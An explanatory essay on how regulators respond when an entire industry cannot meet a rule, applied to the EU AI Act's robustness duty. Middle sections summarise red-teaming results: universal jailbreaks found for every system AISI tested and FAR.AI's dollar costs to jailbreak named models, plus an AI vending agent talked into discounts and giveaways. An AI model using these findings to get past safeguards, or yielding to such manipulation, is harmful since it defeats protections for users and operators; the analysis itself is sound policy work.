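# How regulators behave when an entire industry cannot meet a new technical requirement, and what this implies for the AI Act's robustness duties

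## What can a regulator do when nobody can comply?

MiFID II, a sweeping revision of the EU's rules for financial markets, was due to take effect on 3 January 2017. In October 2015 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national financial-market regulators, warned that neither those regulators nor the trading venues would have the necessary computer systems by then. The European Commission proposed a one-year delay, Out-Law News reported.

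Regulators normally enforce rules on the assumption that few firms break them. If one firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine it or take its product off the market, and its competitors go on serving customers. If every firm is in breach, removing their products would close the market, and fines would raise money without changing what anyone does. But doing nothing would leave customers wrongly believing that the rule protects them.

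Regulators in this position have sometimes practised forbearance, which means choosing not to enforce, or not to fully enforce, a rule that firms are breaking. At other times they have asked for a postponement, a change in the law that makes the rule apply from a later date. Both give firms more time, but firms under forbearance are still breaking the law.

The EU may soon face this problem again. Its AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust, meaning they must keep working as intended despite errors, unusual conditions or deliberate interference. The duty applies to some systems from December 2027 and to the rest from August 2028, and there is real doubt whether any firm can meet it in full.

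### Three kinds of inability

People say "nobody can comply" about three quite different situations.

In some cases no known technique meets the rule, and time and money help only if they lead to an invention. Legislators occasionally create this situation on purpose with a technology-forcing rule, which requires more than existing technology can do in order to make firms develop something better. The US Congress did this with car exhaust limits in 1970. The situation can also arise by accident, when a general word in a statute turns out to require more than engineers can deliver.

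In other cases, such as MiFID II, the technique exists but firms or supervisors are not ready in time. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA note on possible MiFID II delay* lists four problem areas: reference data, transaction reporting, transparency parameters and position reporting. In each, complex systems had to work together from a common start date. Sometimes the rulebook itself is late. EU financial law has three layers: a basic law ("Level 1"), detailed technical standards ("Level 2") and guidance from supervisors ("Level 3"). ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade association, complains about a duty to clear certain interest-rate trades through EU clearing houses. The duty applied from June 2025, but the standards explaining how to fulfil it took effect only eight months later, on 26 February 2026.

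Finally, firms may be able to comply but find it too costly or not want to. During the energy crisis, the EU temporarily let energy companies and other non-financial firms back their trades at clearing houses with uncollateralised bank guarantees. That permission was due to expire in September 2024, some months before a permanent version could take effect. The firms could presumably have paid for other collateral to cover those months.

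Delaying a requirement has a different effect in each case. If firms are unprepared, an extra year can give them time to get ready. If no technique for complying exists, the year helps only if research produces one in that time. If the obstacle is cost, the delay mostly saves firms a year of spending. Regulators often struggle to tell which case applies because firms hold most of the evidence and have an incentive to call an expensive duty impossible.

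Official reasons tend to mix the categories as well. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which moved the AI Act's dates, justifies the change by citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and the risk of a "significant increase in implementation costs". These reasons concern readiness and cost. The recital does not mention requirements that no known technique can meet, and if the robustness duty contains any, the new dates do not make them achievable.

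### The possible responses

Legislators and regulators have roughly eight options:

- Postpone the rule. The Digital Omnibus moved the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.
- Weaken the text. The same law replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning.
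- Define compliance downwards through guidance or standards. The EU's banking authority, the EBA (2025), announced that certain foreign-exchange permissions based on its existing guidelines can count as compliant with a newer article of law until the matching technical standards arrive.
- Announce a grace period, a stated time after a rule applies during which authorities do not punish breaches. Providers of generative AI already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking its output as artificial.
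- Issue a no-action letter, in which a regulator publicly states that it will not prioritise enforcing a rule, or recommends that others do not. In August 2024 the EBA advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcement of the new boundary between banks' trading books and their other holdings.
- Grant conditional relief, open only to firms that meet stated conditions. Inspection bodies already approved under certain EU product laws may assess high-risk AI without a separate AI approval, provided that their earlier approval covered specified requirements and that they apply for the AI one within 18 months.
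- Enforce selectively. An authority might fine the largest maker of CV-sorting software and leave alone smaller rivals whose products have the same flaw.
- Hold the date and enforce in full. Firms once hoped for a delay to reporting duties under EMIR, the EU's derivatives regulation. It never came, and they had three months to get ready, a consultant recalled in Markets Media's *Industry warned to keep working on MiFID II*.

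Postponing, weakening or redefining a rule changes a firm's legal duty. No-action letters and selective enforcement change only the chance that the firm is punished for breaching it. A grace period changes the duty if the legislature enacts it, but only the chance of punishment if an authority merely announces it.

### Who may lawfully do what

A legislature can postpone a deadline, which in the EU requires the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments to act together on a Commission proposal. ESMA's 2015 note on MiFID II set out the legal routes to a delay. The legislature could amend the basic law. The technical standards could set a later date, as they had under the rules for securities depositories, where firms got 24 extra months. Or the national authorities could practise forbearance by all agreeing to start later than the standards required, as several had done in 2006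 when their systems were not ready for the first MiFID. ESMA "is not a legislator", as an official quoted by Markets Media said, but its board had a "strong preference" for changing the basic law, according to a passage of the note that JWG quotes. ESMA (2015) told the Commission that any amendment would need the legislators' early and full involvement.

The Commission can suspend or defer a regulation by itself only where the legislature has given it that power in advance. In June 2025 it used such a power in the EU's bank capital law to defer new market-risk rules to 1 January 2027, subject to objection by Parliament and Council. EMIR likewise lets it temporarily suspend the duty to clear derivatives. The AI Act gives it no comparable power to postpone the dates for high-risk systems. The Commission may waive particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law already gives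 equivalent protection, but this only removes duplication and would not help an industry that cannot meet the requirement under either law.

An agency can usually only set priorities, which it can justify because no agency has the staff to pursue every breach. American law goes furthest in protecting this choice. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. European authorities have less room. When the collateral permission for energy firms was about to lapse, ESMA's *Public statement on the eligibility of uncollateralised public guarantees* (2024) conceded that neither ESMA nor national authorities have any formal power to disapply a directly applicable EU law. But the statement also gave the firms relief without a change in the law, by saying that ESMA expected national authorities "not to prioritise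 their supervisory actions" on the point.

The EU's financial supervisory authorities do have a no-action power, though it is narrower than the name suggests. Under Article 9c of the EBA's founding regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EBA may use it only in exceptional circumstances and for one of three reasons:

- a provision may directly conflict with another EU act;
- missing secondary rules leave legitimate doubt about what the law requires;
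- missing guidelines cause practical difficulty in applying it.

The EBA must then report the problem to the Commission and the national authorities. Where rules conflict or are missing, it must also publish an opinion on what new legislation would fix the problem. In the meantime, it may issue opinions on how supervisors should enforce the provision. Firms' inability to comply is not one of the listed reasons. An industry that cannot comply therefore has to show that the rules are contradictory or incomplete, which is easy enough when standards are late but much harder when the standards exist and no technology can meet them.

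ESMA has a matching power under Article 9a of its own regulation. It issued its first letter under that power on 29 April 2020, one day before new sustainability disclosures for financial benchmarks were due, even though the detailed rules for them were not yet in place. ESMA addressed the letter to national authorities, not to firms. Firms are still bound by the duty, and a customer may still be able to sue them where national law allows.

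ESMA may soon have more scope to issue such letters, under a December 2025 Commission proposal described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025). One new ground would cover market developments that make compliance disproportionately burdensome, which comes much closer to accepting inability to comply as a reason. ISDA welcomed the change but wants the Commission itself to have a general, time-limited power of suspension. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced the Council's position on the wider package, dated 9 October 2026. None of this applies to AI, because the no-action power belongs to financial supervisors. An AI authority would have to announce its priorities to achieve the same effect.

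### Impossibility and proportionality as defences

A firm in breach might argue that the law cannot demand the impossible. The argument has some standing in EU law, because the Court of Justice recognises force majeure, but the test is strict. The circumstances must be abnormal, unforeseeable and outside the firm's control, and the firm must have been unable to avoid their consequences with all due care. An industry that has known about a rule for years will struggle to show that its circumstances were unforeseeable. The argument is harder still to make against product rules, because no firm has to sell the product. An AI company that cannot build a robust hiring tool can comply by not offering one, so "nobody can comply" usually means that nobody can comply and stay in business.

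American courts have been similarly unreceptive to claims of infeasibility. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not reject a state's clean-air plan for being technologically or economically infeasible. The Court left room for polluters to raise such claims later, when the agency draws up a compliance order for a particular polluter.

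Proportionality is a stronger argument, though mostly against the penalty. A firm can ask the Court of Justice to strike down the rule itself as disproportionate, but the Court gives legislators wide latitude on technical and economic choices. Under Article 99 of the amended AI Act, penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", they may include warnings and non-monetary measures, and member states must consider the economic viability of smaller companies. A firm that made a serious attempt to comply and fell short therefore has a decent argument for a small fine or none, though it would struggle to show that it obeyed the law.

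Protection is stronger when the legislature writes it into the duty. One example is the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider that did not intend its system for that purpose complies if it took "reasonable and adequate" measures, and a recital ties adequacy to the state of the art and to demonstrated results. A provider that meets this test is not in breach merely because someone finds a way round its safeguards.

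### The AI Act in outline

The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, for instance in robot-assisted surgery. The Act separately regulates general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which developers build into many systems. A company selling a recruitment tool built on another firm's model is therefore responsible for the robustness of a system whose most important part it did not make.

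Firms can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard, firms that follow it are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

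Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for most Annex III uses, though biometric systems can need an outside inspector, known as a notified body. AI inside a regulated product is assessed under that product's existing procedure. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside inspector, but for high-risk AI they may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent common specifications, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. Manufacturers cannot use this option until those standards or specifications exist.

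National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. They check products on the market and can order fixes, withdrawals or fines. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first category include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to agree or explain why it declines. The Office can fine a company, but it can also accept commitments to comply, make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments.

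## What does the AI Act require on robustness, and can it be met?

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the robustness duty, alongside duties on accuracy and cybersecurity. Its five paragraphs set no numerical requirements. Whether the duty can be met depends on how those paragraphs are read, since no AI company can comply today on the strictest reading and nearly all of them can on the loosest.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

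Article 15(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on its AI Act help site, reproduces the final wording. Recital 74, one of the non-binding notes at the start of the law, gives the main explanation of "appropriate", tying the level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 8 makes both considerations binding for all the high-risk requirements.

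Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) take this as an acknowledgement that good ones are still lacking. They also object that Article 15 gives no metrics or thresholds for acceptable results, which leaves providers unsure what they have to demonstrate. Harmonised standards should fill this gap, but the standards bodies have not finished one on robustness.

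Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use they give customers. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that providers tested for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might lower them.

Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside it or in its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can use backups and fail-safe plans, and recital 75 gives the example of a system that stops safely when it meets an anomaly or leaves the conditions it was designed for. If a system keeps learning after sale, providers must also eliminate the risk that feedback loops reinforce bias, or reduce it as far as possible. A lending tool, for instance, might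 learn only from the loans it approved. It would then have no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and an early bias against some group could become entrenched.

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Providers must choose technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs built to make the model err, and attempts to extract confidential information. Recital 76 adds that providers should consider the computing infrastructure the AI runs on. Under Recital 77, systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can satisfy Article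 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting that law's essential requirements, but they must still meet the AI Act's own requirements on accuracy and robustness.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) separates paragraphs 4 and 5 by cause, with paragraph 4 covering unintended disturbances and paragraph 5 deliberate ones. Engineers would call resilience to deliberate disturbances adversarial robustness, but the Act classes it as cybersecurity. The wording leaves unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A job applicant who doctors a CV to fool the sorting software seems to be one, but the status of a paying customer who uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards is less clear, because the company authorised that customer to use the system.

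Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, trace the penalty for a breach to two provisions. Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements, and Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two figures applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

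### Three readings of the duty

One can read Article 15 as a duty to achieve a result, to follow the best available practice, or to carry out and document a process.

- If it requires a result, the system must actually hold up. When an outsider manages to manipulate it, the provider is in breach.
- If it requires best available practice, the provider must do about as well as current techniques allow. A failure that those techniques would have prevented is a breach, and a failure that nobody knows how to prevent is not.
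- If it requires a process, the provider must identify the risks, choose measures, test the system and keep records. A provider that did all this has complied, even if the system later fails.

Some of the wording supports the demand for a result, but that reading is hard to sustain. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient "as possible", while paragraph 5 omits the qualifier, and a strict lawyer would argue that the legislators did this on purpose. But paragraph 5 also requires measures to respond to attacks and resolve them, which would be pointless in a system that no attack could affect. Paragraph 1 also requires only an appropriate level of robustness, which Nolte and colleagues take to mean the state of the art with an acceptable remaining risk. That matches Article 9, on risk management, under which the provider must reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable.

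Best available practice therefore fits the text best, but it is debatable whose practice counts. The Act refers to the *generally acknowledged* state of the art. Tamponi and colleagues define state-of-the-art practice as good practice that is widely accepted at a given time, which may be some way behind what the most careful company does. A provider could fall well short of the leader and still claim to follow practice that most of the field accepts.

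The process reading has less support in Article 15 itself, but it could easily prevail in practice, since an authority with few engineers will find it easier to check a file than to attack a product. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into things an assessor can verify, and divides these into controls on a firm's processes and tests of its system. For robustness and safety it lists two controls, a backup architecture and a way to hand over to a human, and five tests. Most of these tests, however, check whether the firm has done something. For example, the assessor examines whether the firm hires or employs people to attack its own system and uncover vulnerabilities, and a firm could in principle pass that check even if the results were terrible.

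Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance, so a firm that misses its own threshold cannot comply just by filing the result. This offers some protection, but the firm chooses the threshold, and the only condition is that it suits the system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues fear that vague standards will lead to superficial compliance.

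### How well do current systems withstand attack?

If the law demands a result, the evidence suggests providers will struggle to meet it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023, and tests their safeguards by trying to get past them. A technique that gets past safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The forbidden information its staff extracted this way was almost as accurate as what they could have got from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

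According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers made progress during 2025 in training models to resist malicious attacks, but skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose that a hiring tool resists manipulation 99% of the time, and that 500 people try to manipulate it, each independently of the others. The chance that it resists all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

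0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

So the chance of at least one failure is about 99.3%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the provider would have to cut the failure rate per attempt from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50,000.

Real attempts are seldom independent. People learn from their failures and from each other, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But if a defence blocks a whole class of attack, repeating that attack 500 times achieves nothing. The provider can also limit attempts by detecting and suspending persistent attackers. If it does so after 20 tries, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 18% under the same assumptions. This explains why paragraph 5 lists detection and response as well as prevention. But suspension would do little against 500 job applicants who try once each.

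If Article 15 required a result, a provider with this 99% tool would be in breach after almost any large recruitment campaign. If it required best available practice, the authority would need to know whether comparable tools fail less often than 1 time in 100. If a documented process were enough, the provider could comply by measuring the failure rate, explaining why it considered the remaining risk acceptable and recording what it did about that risk.

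### The gap between developers

On the best-practice reading, the fact that some systems fail far more easily than others matters more than the fact that they all fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, compares four leading models. The researchers used the same attacks on each model under the same conditions, with several hundred thousand prompts. They then estimated what an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

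It cost $58 to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000, over 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

AISI had found a similar difference a year or so earlier between two systems released six months apart. Its experts defeated one system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The other took them more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute also found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how hard they are to attack, with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. It attributed the differences mostly to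 how much effort and money each developer had spent on defences.

FAR.AI's result is consistent with AISI's finding that every system can be broken. FAR.AI's headline prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and the researchers held some attacks back. When they allowed for real expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. An automated test found no universal jailbreak for two models, but each may well have one that a patient expert would find.

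The claim that the industry cannot comply is therefore only partly right. Nobody can build a general-purpose model that withstands every attacker, but several developers could clearly do better, because their competitors already do. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against these attacks in their products. It has assembled those defences into a proposed minimum standard.

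If the law requires perfection, every firm is in breach, but if it requires what the better firms already do, only the weaker firms are in breach, and an authority can enforce the duty against them in the ordinary way.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions. The test covered just four models, and FAR.AI measured how well they refuse to help with weapons and cyber attacks, the areas where developers have concentrated their defences. AISI found safeguards much easier to defeat outside biological misuse, even on the same model. A developer that leads FAR.AI's ranking might have done little to stop a job applicant from influencing a CV score, and one cannot infer the equivalent price for a hiring tool from the $14,000 figure.

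FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A small company cannot match that, although it can often buy a model from a developer that has. Whether the law can expect it to do so depends partly on whether methods used by two or three rich companies count as "generally acknowledged". FAR.AI observes that the methods are publicly described, which supports counting them.

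### When the duty reaches general-purpose models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, but Article 15 applies to high-risk *systems*. A language model is a component, and releasing one does not by itself place its developer under the Article 15 duty. The duty arises in three main situations.

The most common case will probably be a company that builds a high-risk product on another firm's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through this case with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a recruitment tool that uses an outside model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The tool's provider is responsible for the whole system but may not be able to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, particularly when the model is proprietary. If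 such a company says it cannot comply, it might mean only that its supplier will not answer its questions. More disclosure could remove that obstacle without any advance in technology.

A developer's own general-purpose product can also be a high-risk system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026. Under the draft, a chatbot or similar system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. If those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough.

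Finally, a customer who turns a general-purpose system into a tool for scoring exams, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. This gives developers a legal reason to rule out such uses, and customers who proceed anyway could have to meet the robustness duty without the developer's help.

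Article 55 sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, and recital 115 lists the circumvention of safety measures among the dangers that this protection should address. Article 55 therefore covers jailbreaks of the kind that AISI and FAR.AI study, even when no high-risk system is involved.

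Article 55 does not require that attacks fail. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code involves modelling how harm might occur, bringing in independent evaluators, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin for uncertainty. If it is not, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back until safeguards improve. A developer can do all this and still have a model that an expert can jailbreak, but it would find it harder to argue that its safeguards are "adequate" if a beginner could defeat them for $58.

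### Noise, faults and changed conditions

Providers can show much more about how their systems handle accidental disturbances than about how they handle attacks. A tester can take a random sample of noisy or damaged inputs and count the failures. If the system handles 3,000 of them without failing, the tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. That low rate gives little assurance against an attacker, who can deliberately search for an input that causes a failure, even if only one in a million does.

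Owotogbe and colleagues explain how to turn such a test into a claim that an auditor can check. The provider names the system, the behaviour that must hold, the disturbance and the criterion for passing. It might claim that an image classifier will keep a stated minimum accuracy when a stated level of random noise is added to the images. The auditor then adds the noise and measures the accuracy. Similar tests can use blur, fog or changes in lighting. For some systems, engineers can also prove mathematically that a property holds for every input within a defined range, though the proofs rest on restrictive assumptions.

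A provider can meet even a demand for a result if the claim is limited in this way, but it has then shown robustness only within those limits. A classifier that copes with noise may fail in fog. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical systems that both look for disease in images using the same general type of neural network. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. The other, for tuberculosis, was trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones. Both groups compared how well their system separated sick from healthy cases before and after the disturbance. Neither test could replace the other, and a single threshold for "medical imaging" would not have captured what either one measured.

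Robustness to changed conditions is harder to test than robustness to noise, because the tester has to guess what will change. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because employees kept talking the model into discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. No statistical test of the first office would have predicted that. The example is relevant to the AI Act because Article 15 refers specifically to faults that arise from interaction with people.

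A provider could respond by promising robustness only under mild and familiar conditions. Its system would then pass the provider's own tests but leave customers exposed under all other conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to be as resilient as possible. The fail-safe plans in paragraph 4 are a better way to handle conditions that nobody foresaw. For example, a CV-sorting tool does not need to score every unusual application correctly if it can detect such applications and pass them to a person.

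## Why do regulators go easy when every firm is in breach?

If Article 15 required a result, most providers that build high-risk systems on language models would probably be in breach at the same time, and enforcement against all of them would be harder to justify than enforcement against a single offender.

### One violator or ten

Suppose ten firms each supply a service worth €1 billion a year to their customers. One of them breaks a safety rule, and closing that firm would prevent €100 million of harm. Its nine rivals can take over the business, so customers would lose only 5% of the value, or €50 million, mostly through the trouble of switching. Closing the firm is worth it because the harm prevented exceeds the customers' loss.

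Now suppose all ten firms break the rule. Closing them all would prevent €1 billion of harm, but customers would lose the full €10 billion because no rival would be left to take over.

The regulator could instead close just one of the ten firms. Customers would again lose about €50 million, but they would move to firms with the same fault, so much of the harm would continue. The closure would be worthwhile mainly if it frightened the other nine into complying, which can only happen if they are able to comply.

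These figures are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. If each firm did €1.5 billion of harm a year, the regulator should close all ten.

### Why firms do not believe a promise to be strict

A regulator that foresees this problem might announce that it will close every violator, however many there are. If firms believed the threat, they would comply and the regulator would never have to carry it out. But once all ten firms have failed to comply, closing them does more harm than good. The firms can work this out beforehand, so they doubt the threat. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to follow once firms have failed to comply.

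Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, modelled this problem in banking. When only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them, so the regulator need not rescue any. When many fail together, too few healthy banks remain to buy them all. Outside investors may have the money, but they would run the banks' assets less well, so the regulator does better to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks anticipate this, which gives them a reason to take the same risks as their competitors.

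The Minneapolis Fed's *Too Correlated to Fail* illustrates this with banks that can lend to home buyers in either Florida or New York. One state will have a high default rate, but nobody knows which. If banks expected no rescue, they would split their lending between the two. But suppose every other bank lends only in Florida. A bank that joins them profits if Florida does well and can expect a rescue if it does badly. A bank that lends only in New York can't expect a rescue if New York does badly, because it will be the only one to fail.

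Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to copy other banks. A government may rescue a large bank that fails alone, but a small bank can usually hope for rescue only if many others fail too.

The same reasoning applies to a technical rule. If nine of the ten firms comply, the tenth can expect punishment, so it has good reason to comply too. But it can expect leniency if none of the others comply, and any money it spends on compliance then puts it at a disadvantage. Firms may or may not delay for this reason in practice.

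Economists have proposed several ways to restore the incentive. In an earlier version of their paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggested selling failed banks cheaply to the survivors, which rewards a bank for staying sound when others fail. They also suggested part-nationalising rescued banks, which makes rescue less attractive to their owners. According to *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, a regulator can also lend survivors the money to buy failed banks. This works as well as a bailout once a crisis has begun, and it gives banks a reason to differ from one another beforehand.

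*Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a tournament where the government supports the best-performing banks and closes or merges the worst. This threat is easier to believe because the government never has to close the whole industry, and each bank has a reason to avoid coming last. A technical regulator could do the same only if it could reliably rank products by how badly they fail the requirement. FAR.AI's comparison of four AI models comes close to such a ranking for weapons and cyber misuse, but nothing similar exists for hiring tools.

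### How governments treated failing banks in 21 countries

Governments do seem to be more lenient towards a failing bank when other banks are weak. Brown and Dinç found this in *Too Many to Fail* (2011), an empirical study with the same title as the model. They followed the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions bought a further 32.

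Those purchases complicate the analysis, because nobody knows whether a bank that a competitor bought in 1996 would have failed in 1998. Brown and Dinç therefore used a competing-risks hazard model. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens to banks that have not yet experienced it. The model estimates one hazard for government takeover or closure and another for purchase by another bank, and allows the two to be related.

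After accounting for each bank's size, income and capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), the researchers found that the hazard of takeover or closure also varied with the average capital of the country's other large banks. This suggests that governments did not judge each bank only on its own condition. The hazard was about 15 to 40% higher when the other banks were healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were weak (at the 25th). For example, a failing bank with a 4% chance of government action in a given year among weak peers would have a 4.6 to 5.6% chance among healthy ones.

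A bad economy is unlikely to explain this leniency, because it should lead to more takeovers when banks are weak, and Brown and Dinç found fewer. Their result held after they controlled for growth, inflation, interest rates and banking crises. But the effect is moderate, and governments still took over many banks in weak systems, so a bank could not count on leniency just because its competitors were in trouble too.

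Brown and Dinç found no sign that governments held back because they feared one failure would bring down the bank's lenders, although their yearly data could easily miss short-term loans between banks. Public finances did seem to matter, since the effect was weaker in countries with a budget surplus or a small deficit, whose governments could better afford to clean up a failed bank.

### The savings and loan crisis

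The classic example of forbearance that raised the final bill is the crisis at US savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in savings and lent them out as mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more but earned no more on their old loans. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The separate fund that insured thrift deposits held only $6.3 billion.

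The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, decided to wait for interest rates to fall. It cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured accounts to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982, and it relaxed the accounting rules. Suppose a failed thrift owed savers $100,000 and held mortgages worth $80,000. A healthy thrift that took it over could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill, count it as capital and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill equalled two-thirds of the industry's official capital. Loosening the definition of compliance later limited the Board's power to act, because it could take enforcement action only on the basis of the official figures.

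Interest rates did fall, and many thrifts returned to profit. But the owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose by making risky loans, since they would keep any profit and the insurance fund would bear most of any loss. New laws had just given thrifts more freedom to lend to property developers, and insured savers had no reason to avoid reckless thrifts. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984. The competition for deposits hurt sound firms too. In Texas, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts had to pay savers at least half a percentage point more in interest.

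*Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987) described the insolvent thrifts as "zombies". It blamed both the insurance fund, for its forbearance, and Congress, for refusing the fund the staff and money it needed. A total of 1,043 thrifts failed from 1986 to 1995. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut) puts the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

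The difference between $25 billion and $153 billion overstates the cost of waiting. Almost 500 new thrifts opened between 1980 and 1986, and property markets later collapsed, so closing the 415 in 1983 would not have prevented all the later losses. Kane and Yu (1994) review more careful estimates in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*. DeGennaro and Thomson followed 952 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of 1979, and found that delay cost $6 billion to $12 billion more than prompt action would have. Rudolph traced 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982. By 1987, 68 had recovered, 92 had merged or closed, and 77 were still insolvent.

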